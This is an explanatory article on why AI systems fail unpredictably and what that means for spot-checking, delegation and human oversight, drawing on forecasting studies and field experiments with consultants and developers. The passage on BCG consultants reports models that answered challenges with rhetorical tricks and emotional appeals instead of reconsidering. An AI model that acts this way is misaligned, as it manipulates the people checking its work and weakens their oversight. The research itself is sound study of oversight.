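# Unpredictable AI failure and what it means for human oversight, spot-checking and delegation

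## What it means for an AI system to fail unpredictably

An AI system fails unpredictably when the people who rely on it cannot predict which of its outputs will be wrong. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, are especially prone to this because their failures are not confined to tasks that people find difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) points to AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also shows that several leading models give wrong answers when asked how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Researchers call this uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly the jagged frontier. It is a nuisance for users and a harder problem for supervisors, who must choose which outputs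 to check when they cannot check them all.

Suppose two systems read invoices and enter the amounts in a company's books. Each is right 90% of the time, so each gets 100 of the same 1,000 invoices wrong. One system's errors are clustered and all fall on the 120 handwritten invoices, while the other's are scattered and can occur on any invoice. A clerk who supervises the clustered system can correct all 100 errors by reading the handwritten invoices, without checking the other 880. If the clerk reads 120 of the scattered system's entries instead, they will find about 12 errors and miss about 88. To catch the rest, the clerk must read all 1,000, which may defeat the purpose of buying the system.

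Developers usually summarize their tests of AI agents with one average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that this figure does not distinguish agents that fail predictably from agents that fail unpredictably. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, when a person reads its work before it takes effect, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

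A system's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong, and its error location is which particular outputs those are. The clerk may know the scattered system's error rate precisely and know nothing about its error location. A system fails unpredictably for a given observer when that observer cannot anticipate which outputs will be wrong much better than the error rate alone would allow.

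Much of the checking that institutions apply to human work depends on knowing something about where errors are likely to occur. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give the example of casinos, which rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, and someone who gets calculus wrong will often admit to not knowing it. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models err at seemingly random points, and as confidently as when they are right. Their essay doesn't measure this, and errors that seem random may still follow a pattern.

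### Foreseeing an error and catching one

A person can anticipate a wrong output before the system produces it or recognise it afterwards. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes forecasting AI success and failure as a research field of its own, calls these two kinds of predictor anticipative and reactive. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot a question because they expect a poor answer is predicting anticipatively, while someone who reads the answer and rejects it is predicting reactively. Judging is easier with the output in hand, but somebody must run the system first, and sometimes that is too late. For example, passengers in a self-driving car would want to know how likely it is to fail before it sets off into the mountains.

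Predicting an AI system's errors and detecting them are separate abilities, and a person may have either one without the other. Few people would expect a model to miscount coffee mugs, yet anyone who looks at the picture can catch the mistake. With a long technical argument, a reader may strongly suspect an error somewhere but be unable to find it. The difference greatly affects how much a supervisor has to check, because people can detect errors only in outputs they are already examining, while predicting errors would let the supervisor leave some outputs unexamined.

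### Predictable to whom?

Whether a system's failures are predictable depends on who is predicting them as well as on the system. The clerk can foresee the clustered system's errors only because the clerk can see handwriting. If the errors had instead fallen on invoices whose totals leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, they would be just as regular, but the clerk could predict them no better than the scattered system's errors.

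*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into its definition. Let i be a task, s the system and u the user, and let V be the validity of the outcome, meaning how correct, safe or otherwise good it is, with v the value that in fact occurs. A predictor p̂ looks at the task, the system and the user and assigns a probability to each possible value of V. A scoring rule S then charges it a penalty, low if it gave a high probability to what happened and high if it did not. The unpredictability Q is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in a family F can reach, where the subscript b is the family's budget of data, computing power or features:

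Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

The average E runs over the tasks, systems and users that actually come up, and over whatever chance there is in the outcome. (A fuller version of the formula replaces the single task with a whole history of interactions and lets the forecast reach into the future.)

A common choice for S is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of an error and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. In the invoice example, a clerk who knows only the error rate must forecast a 10% chance of error for every invoice, for an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the forecast can also depend on whether the invoice is handwritten, the average penalty drops to about 0.017 for the clustered system but stays at 0.09 for the scattered one. The clustered system's remaining penalty is entirely due to the 20 handwritten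 invoices it got right.

The paper gives the example of six self-driving systems, A to F, which all have an expected validity of 62.5% over roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. A simple logistic function (a smooth curve that turns a measurement into a probability) forecasts A's performance well from the windingness of the road alone, and B's from the fog alone. Forecasting C and D requires both features. For E and F, even both features do not help much, though a more complex family of functions might capture the pattern, if there is one. Passengers who know the road can decide whether to let A drive. They could not reliably make that decision for F, although it drives just as well on average. The paper calls the conditions in which a system is predicted to perform well its validity envelope.

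A system that always fails gets the best possible unpredictability score, zero, and so does one that never fails. The paper therefore proposes weighing predictability against validity. In a competition that set AI agents navigation tasks, for example, "Sparklemotion" was more accurate than "Juohmaru" but much harder to predict, so a user might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

Whether an AI system fails unpredictably depends on who or what is making the prediction. The predictor may be a person, the system itself through the confidence it reports, or a separate model trained on records of past successes and failures. These predictors have different information. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, collected ratings of each question's difficulty and feasibility from human experts and from the models. The experts'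 ratings tracked the models' accuracy in the expected direction and predicted it better than the models' self-reports did.

### Errors of chance and errors of habit

The scattered system's errors could arise in two ways. It may have a 10% chance of error on every invoice each time it runs, so that a second run would get a different hundred wrong. Or it may misread the same hundred invoices on every run, and those hundred have nothing in common that a clerk would notice. Nobody could tell which from a single run.

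Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running a model many times on the same task and splitting its error into parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a system's error that stays the same from run to run, such as a tendency to pick one particular wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where none is. For example, an invoice can be scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, with error measured as the squared distance from 1. A machine with a 10% chance of getting any invoice wrong then has a bias² of 0.01, a variance of 0.09, and an error-incoherence of 0.9. A machine that always gets the same 10% of invoices wrong has the same total error of 0.1, but all of it is bias,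 so its error-incoherence is 0.

Running the machine more than once can help with chance errors but not with fixed ones. If the chance errors are independent, taking the majority answer from three runs leaves at most 2.8% of the entries wrong, and disagreements between runs suggest where the clerk should look. A machine with fixed errors makes the same hundred mistakes in every run, so comparing the runs doesn't reveal them.

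Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined records of two Llama models (openly released by Meta) that had each tried 522 software problems at least four times. Problem difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same problem accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from particular models being suited to particular problems. These are older models, and the proportions may well have changed since. But as long as the run-to-run share is large, it limits how well anyone can predict failure by studying the task.

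A high score for a predictor can hide this limit. Shi and Assunção imagine a model that succeeds 90% of the time on easy problems and 10% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A predictor that knows only whether a problem is hard will rank a random failure as riskier than a random success 90% of the time. But if it is given a successful run and a failed run on the same problem, it can do no better than chance at identifying the failure.

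The newest models still make random errors, even on simple tasks. The five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96% to 98% of their easy questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on all of several repeated runs and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. All five reached 100% when one correct answer among the attempts was enough, so they could answer every question but did not do so consistently. Changes in wording have a similar effect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests a model on at least five wordings of each question and classes the question as reliable if the model is right on all of them, brittle if it is right on some, and absent if it is right on none. A correct answer to a brittle question is evidence that the model can handle that wording, but weaker evidence that it can handle the same question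 worded differently.

Errors that come from a model's training can look just as random to people. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that a language model should be understood through the task it was trained to do, which is predicting text. It should then do worse when the right answer is an improbable string of words, even if the task is simple, and they found that models had trouble counting words and reversing lists. In the preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 had to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It once answered with the well-known saying "We are what we repeatedly do" instead of the right text. Other answers contained words such as "decryption", apparently picked up from the instructions. A researcher who knew how probable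 the right answer was could have predicted some of these failures, but a user judging by how hard the decoding looked could not, and might well agree with Schneier and Sanders that the errors are random.

### Erratic systems and better-informed ones

People may also be unable to foresee a system's errors because it knows more than they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this epistemic efficiency in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if the observer cannot predict any directional bias in its estimates. A superintelligence might not know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but we should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because any reasoning we could use to predict that error would also be available to it, and it would already have made the correction. Similarly,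 share prices in heavily traded markets are often wrong, but hardly anyone can say beforehand in which direction.

Unforeseen failure on easy tasks is not a sign of such efficiency. The observer is equally ignorant beforehand in both cases, but studying a share price doesn't give them a better price, while looking at the mugs immediately gives them a better count, which they could have supplied before the model answered. The person could do that task better than the system, and only didn't know that it was one where they needed to step in.

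### The argument about oversight

To delegate is to hand a class of tasks to a system. The supervisor must then choose how much of the output to review, which may be none. Exhaustive checking means reviewing every output before anyone uses it. A spot check is a review of some outputs, and it can serve two purposes that are easily confused: finding errors and judging the outputs that nobody reviewed. The clerk who reads 120 of the scattered system's entries at random and finds 12 wrong has a fair estimate of the error rate, but the other 88 errors are still in the books.

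With these terms the argument that unpredictable failure undermines ordinary supervision goes as follows.

1. People cannot locate the errors of capable AI systems in advance. Their guesses about which outputs will be wrong do little better than the error rate alone.
2. No region of tasks is therefore safe to leave unchecked. A safe operating region would be a recognisable set of tasks on which the system does not err, declines to answer, or errs in ways a person will catch, to a stated tolerance, and people have no means of recognising one.
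3. Checking the outputs that look hard therefore misses much. If errors do not follow human difficulty, a reviewer who reads the hardest-looking 30% of outputs will see only about 30% of the errors.
4. Checking everything is costly, and the cost can consume what the system was supposed to save.
5. Oversight of such systems therefore needs some basis other than people's sense of where the errors will be.

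The premises call for different kinds of evidence. Experiments can test whether people are able to locate errors, an ability that may vary by field or improve with practice. The claim about safe regions also depends on how many errors are tolerable, since a company that can accept one wrong invoice in ten doesn't need to know which one is wrong. The claim about hard-looking outputs requires errors to be about as common on easy tasks as on hard ones, so finding some errors on easy tasks is not enough to support it. The effort of checking everything depends on how long it takes to verify an answer compared with producing one, which differs greatly between a column of figures and a legal opinion.

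## How well people anticipate where a system will fail

Researchers can test whether people foresee an AI system's errors by showing them a task, asking how likely the system is to get it right, and comparing their forecasts with the results. In such tests, people rely heavily on the assumption that the system is likely to fail at tasks a person would find hard, which works well for predicting other humans' errors.

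Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured human difficulty as the share of people who got each problem wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, answered 82% of the problems correctly, against 67% for the average person, and its successes were uncorrelated with human difficulty. The 911 participants who predicted its answers, with money at stake, expected a correlation anyway. Their forecasts fell as the problems got harder for people, about half as steeply as those of another 222 participants who predicted a random person's answers. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than a hard one, which would be sensible with a pupil but not with a system whose errors are unrelated to human difficulty.

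Projection can also make people too pessimistic. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot called Dewey, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers that other parents had rated as equally useless but more or less reasonable. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable, human mistake than advice on baby food. Afterward, 49% of parents who saw the more reasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the less reasonable ones. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so its strange mistakes were weaker evidence about its other answers than the parents thought.

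How difficult people find a task is sometimes a reasonable guide to whether an AI system will fail at it. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that several families of language models are less often correct on tasks that people find harder. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answer correctly ("lantern") and that GPT-4o often gets wrong ("torch"), but a few mismatches like this are compatible with broad agreement. Predicting failure from human difficulty therefore works tolerably for some systems and tasks and fails for others, and a user who sees only the task can't easily tell which case they are in.

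### Generalizing from one answer to the next

Most users can judge from more than the task itself, because they have seen the system answer other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use that experience. Their human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), is a person's belief, after seeing model f's response to question x′, that the model will answer another question x correctly.

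In an online survey, respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems picked because they were difficult for language models. The survey collected 18,972 judgements.

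In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and over seven rounds they drew most new pairs from the top tenth of its ranking. As a result, the full collection overstates how often one answer affects expectations about another. They tested BERT on 492 further pairs, each judged by at least eight people. Its AUROC was 0.81, meaning it ranked a pair that changed beliefs above one that did not 81% of the time (chance would be 50%). Predictions based only on whether the earlier question had been answered correctly scored 0.60, and GPT-4, prompted with ten examples, scored 0.64.

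People therefore generalize in regular ways, but these do not necessarily match the model's behaviour. According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer changes people's expectations more often than a right one, with an average probability of 0.46 against 0.32. If a model answers a basic question about colour correctly, people are unlikely to revise their view of its ability in chemistry, but if it answers incorrectly they may well do so. This resembles the projection that Dreyfuss and Raux found. Generalizing from one answer misled respondents about Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta. After seeing it keep track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle, they became more confident about its answer to another with nearly the same wording, which it failed.

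### How a more capable model can do worse

A standard test fixes the questions in advance and averages the results:

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

Here p(x) is the share of the test made up of question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if not. In ordinary use people choose what to ask, and Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of x among the questions that people give to this particular model:

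Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

A model that can answer everything another model can, and more, may still score lower when people choose which questions to give each model, though it couldn't on a fixed set of questions. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a broader model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users soon find out that the first model only does arithmetic, give it only arithmetic, and get no wrong answers. They see the broader model solve multivariable problems, reasonably conclude that it can do the simpler single-variable ones, and give it all three kinds. If they ask equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any two models related in this way, provided neither is always right or always wrong, some pattern of human choices makes the more capable one do worse. The proof doesn't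 show how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

They looked for it in eight models, using BERT's estimates in place of people's beliefs. Let b be the belief that the model will answer a question correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each forecast earns

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

which gives credit for confidence in right answers and for doubt about wrong ones. The weight α sets how much the wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a user who hands over a question only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 a threshold of 99%. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the small model Alpaca 7B had the lowest, 0.466. GPT-4 still led at 90%. At 99% it came last with 0.379, and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

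These figures do show a reversal, but it is small. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about those questions. The scores imply that people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. People's lack of doubt about either model is more striking than the difference between the two. A capable model answers more of the sampled questions correctly, which raises people's confidence generally, including on questions it will fail. When mistakes matter little, its extra right answers more than make up for this, but when mistakes are very serious, the misplaced confidence dominates the score. Vafa and colleagues point out that beliefs may change as people get to know these models. Their respondents generalized from only one answer, while someone who uses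 a model every day has seen thousands.

### Learning where the errors are

The best-known experiments on learning from such experience predate chatbots. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn a system's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. Participants played an online game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or not. For each object, the player could accept Marvin's label, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button that always gave the correct label but earned nothing. When Marvin is right 80% of the time, accepting every label also earns nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. The true labels were random, so players could not learn to label the objects themselves and could make money only by learning when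 Marvin failed.

Players could anticipate Marvin's errors when the rule behind them was simple. For one player, Marvin always erred on small circles and only on those. The player first learned to distrust small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to distrust those too, slipped once more on a red one, and then played perfectly. Players earned less when the errors followed a two-part rule, such as "red squares or small circles". They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

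Randomness in Marvin's failures hurt players more. In some versions Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on any others. Players still improved with practice, though they found it harder to trust Marvin. In another version it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, and the share of correct choices stayed close to 50% throughout, although someone who knew and followed the rule would have been right about 85% of the time. Some players may have had little reason to look for the rule, because accepting Marvin's labels on objects outside the rule earned an average of only 1 cent. Each condition had only 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam, which if anything makes people look better at learning than they are.

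A language model is closer to the noisy version of Marvin, and a written request has far more features than a coloured shape. People can still learn coarse differences. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants make 60 choices between a human and an AI, with feedback each time, on two colour-coded sets of problems. Humans did better than the AI on the blue set (78% correct against 66%) and much worse on the green set (23% against 66%). At the end, 55% of participants correctly chose humans for blue and the AI for green, but 34% chose the AI for both. When the researchers removed the AI's name and other humanlike details and described it as a "black box", these figures became 73% and 15%. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

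### When an update moves the errors

People's knowledge of a system can go out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors and may make worse decisions than before.

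They tested this by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through a game of 150 rounds. For some players, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, so a Marvin that had failed on blue squares now failed only on small blue squares. These players did better than they would have without the update. For others, the updated Marvin failed on objects it used to get right, and they did worse than they would have without the update because they had to relearn where it failed.

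Bansal and colleagues define an updated system's compatibility as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. They trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved the classifiers' ability to rank cases, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility with little loss of performance at first, but further gains reduced performance noticeably. Chatbot providers replace their models often, so their users may face the same problem. However, these experiments used small classifiers and a game, and the size of the effect could be quite different with a language model.

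Direct replications with language models are scarce. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper on mental models in human-AI teams, still notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error. The nearest follow-up is *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had taught people where GPT-3.5-turbo tended to fail on MMLU and found that the answers people and the model produced together were no more accurate. Stringham and colleagues suspected that the problem was the measure, since someone may know that the model is unreliable on a question but be unable to answer it themselves. They asked 20 participants whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, before and after teaching them its strengths and weaknesses.

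Eighteen of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures better after the lesson, and the average improvement was large (a standardized difference of 0.88). The accuracy of their predictions rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions of the model's weaknesses to questions they didn't clearly fit. One participant was still right only 25% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence that teaching works, because the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they saw the same questions twice, and no comparison group went without the lesson.

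Teaching users to anticipate a model's errors also requires that the model have identifiable weaknesses. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one needs and looked for skills where a model was wrong at least a third of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five such skills accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, only one skill qualified, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors, so even a user who knew about that weakness would have no warning of most of the model's mistakes. The researchers left out one skill on which accuracy was zero, which would have been the easiest weakness to teach.

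### Where people predict well

People can predict some complex systems quite well. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that this depends on three conditions. The concept behind the algorithm must be available, meaning people readily think of it. It must be compact, a single idea rather than several combined. And it must be aligned, so that the algorithm applies the concept as the person would. The researchers showed 1,250 participants social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the ranking, and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Predictions were most accurate for algorithms that met all three conditions, including some built on large language models. When any condition failed, predictions were close to random, even for an algorithm that only counted words.

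This is good evidence against the idea that a system's internal complexity prevents people from predicting it. It is weaker evidence about whether people can predict errors, because participants predicted what an algorithm would do, whether or not it was correct. Suppose a model has to pick out posts about politics. A person can predict most of its choices by judging which posts are about politics. If those judgements are correct, the model's errors are exactly the cases where it departs from them, and the alignment condition fails in those cases. The person could therefore predict 95% of the model's outputs but none of its errors.

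*SciPredict* tests how well models and human experts forecast experimental results. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% of its 405 questions right, and human experts got about 20%. The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The experts' ratings also predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. The models were no more accurate on questions they rated highly feasible than on those they rated infeasible.

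Three quarters of the experts held doctorates. The experts worked on questions in their own specialties and rated each question while trying to answer it. A supervisor who anticipated failures this way would be redoing much of the system's work. The models were also wrong at least 74% of the time, so the experts were mostly picking out the minority of questions the models could answer. Their success doesn't guarantee that they could find the occasional error in a system that is nearly always right.

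### How strong the premise is

The evidence suggests that people can often foresee which kinds of task a system will do worse on, but are much less able to say which particular outputs will be wrong. The claim that their guesses do little better than the error rate alone is too general, since the experts in *SciPredict* did better, as did players who worked out a simple rule for Marvin's errors.

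A person can know which group of outputs is riskier and still be only slightly better at predicting individual errors. Suppose a clerk checks 1,000 invoices, 100 of them wrong, and correctly judges that one half has an error rate of 15% and the other half 5%. The clerk has identified a threefold difference in risk, but using these rates instead of predicting a 10% chance of error for every invoice lowers the average Brier penalty only from 0.09 to 0.0875, because even in the riskier half 85% of the invoices are right.

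Most of the evidence on single cases concerns older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, or artificial systems like Marvin. Newer models might have errors that are easier to learn, and people who work with one model every day may have learned more than a short experiment can teach. It would be strong evidence against the premise that individual failures are unpredictable if experienced users of a current model, forecasting its success on each task before seeing the output, clearly beat a forecaster who knew only the average error rate for that kind of task. The test would need new tasks, both easy and hard, so that nobody could succeed by remembering earlier answers or by predicting failure on every task that looked difficult. It would also have to be large, because at the error rates Kelly and colleagues found for the best models, a thousand easy questions would yield only 20 to 40 errors.

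## Field experiments in which professionals misjudged where AI would help

Professionals know their work and have a stake in getting it right, so they might judge when to use AI better than survey respondents do. Researchers have tested this by having professionals do realistic tasks from their own jobs with or without AI. The professionals made three kinds of mistake. Some misjudged the AI's ability on a task, expecting a good answer where it would give a bad one, or the reverse. Some misjudged their own gain, for example by believing that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Others saw a bad answer and failed to reject it.

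These mistakes can occur separately. A lawyer who relies on a chatbot to summarize a court ruling and gets a wrong summary has misjudged the chatbot's ability. If the lawyer notices the error and reads the ruling instead, the client is not harmed, but the lawyer has lost some time and may still remember the chatbot as having helped.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The term "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), 758 BCG consultants did realistic consulting tasks, some with help from the April 2023 version of GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time. The researchers released a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the final version in 2026.

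In their account, a single project can include tasks on both sides of the frontier. AI improves people's work on tasks inside it, but its inaccurate answers can make their work worse on tasks outside it. The frontier therefore depends on the user as well as the model, since a wrong answer does little damage if the user always catches it.

The researchers randomly assigned consultants to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short training package of videos and documents on writing prompts. In each condition, about half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market and the rest worked on a business case. The shoe project had 18 tasks, such as brainstorming ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts for this kind of work.

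The researchers designed the business case to be a task that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would do badly without a lot of guidance. They modeled it on the cases BCG uses in job interviews. Consultants had to tell the chief executive of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion when given the instructions, the spreadsheet and the notes.

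| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Average grade for the shoe tasks (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Time to reach the last shoe task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Correct on the brand case | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Time spent on the brand case | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 finished more tasks, worked faster and got higher grades from people who did not know who had used AI. They were also faster on the brand case, but recommended the wrong brand more often than consultants without AI. Most of those without AI solved the case, so the consultants clearly had the skill to do it. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026), in *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, attributes the drop to over-reliance, with consultants following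 GPT-4's analysis to the wrong conclusion. That is the most likely explanation, and it makes the case mainly an example of failing to reject a bad answer. It is harder to say whether the consultants also misjudged GPT-4's ability, because the experiment measured their recommendations, not how well they expected GPT-4 to do.

The prompt training slightly improved the shoe work, but on the brand case trained consultants did worse than those who had GPT-4 alone. Chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The trained consultants also spent about five minutes less on the case, which may mean that they checked less.

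Wrong recommendations were more convincing when consultants had used GPT-4. Separate graders, who did not know the right answer, scored how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. The estimates of Dell'Acqua and colleagues imply a score of about 7 out of 10 for a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4, while right recommendations written without it averaged about 6. A manager who judged only the quality of the argument would tend to prefer the wrong one. (The estimate is rough, because only about 20 of the consultants without AI got the case wrong.)

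Asking the model to defend its answer may not help. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) describes a study of 244 BCG consultants, the same number as had GPT-4 for the brand case. When they challenged an analysis, the model responded with further arguments and appeals to credibility and emotion instead of reconsidering it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the replies could also include large amounts of data that nobody had requested. Hila Lifshitz, an author of both studies, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That seems too strong if these are the same consultants, because most of them still chose the right brand. The finding is still a good reason to check a doubtful answer against the original documents instead of asking the model whether it is sure.

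All of the harm in this experiment came from one case, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would fail. The result shows that access to AI can make skilled people worse at something they would otherwise get right, but the experiment didn't measure how often consultants meet such tasks, and a newer model might well solve this one. The researchers tried their tasks with GPT-4 to find out which side of the frontier they were on. A firm could do the same for work it repeats often, though it would have to test again after each update.

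Some consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too little on the shoe project. BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Generative AI* (2023) concludes that people mistrust AI where it can contribute most and trust it too much where it is weak. About 90% of participants did better creative work with GPT-4, and those who did not try to edit its output did best. This suggests that people underestimated it, but the consultants chose whether to edit, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

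### Developers who believed they were faster

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that measured both the beliefs and the performance of 16 experienced open-source developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

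The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The proportional change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. The adjustment mattered, because the tasks on which the coin allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. Their raw average time was 34% longer, but after the adjustment the difference was 19%.

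Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts also forecast reductions, averaging 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine-learning specialists.

The developers had a good idea of which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect their own completion times. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not.

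The developers probably also misjudged the AI's ability on some tasks. Having the option to use AI shouldn't slow down a developer who wants to finish quickly and knows when it will help. But speed may not have been their only aim. Some found the work easier with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A developer may reasonably prefer an easier hour of work to a harder 50 minutes, but not because they mistakenly believe the easier work takes less time.

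Unlike the consultants, who made wrong recommendations because of GPT-4's mistakes, these developers rejected bad answers and mostly lost time. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three quarters of them said that they read every line of AI-written code. In a sample of screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, so checking can explain some of the slowdown but not all of it. They also spent time writing prompts, waiting, and making attempts that failed. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing the changes and writing the code by hand.

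The setting was unfavourable for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew much about them that nobody had written down. AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of task they had most experience with. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help considerably.

### What changed with newer coding tools

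METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out much of a programming task on their own. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero.

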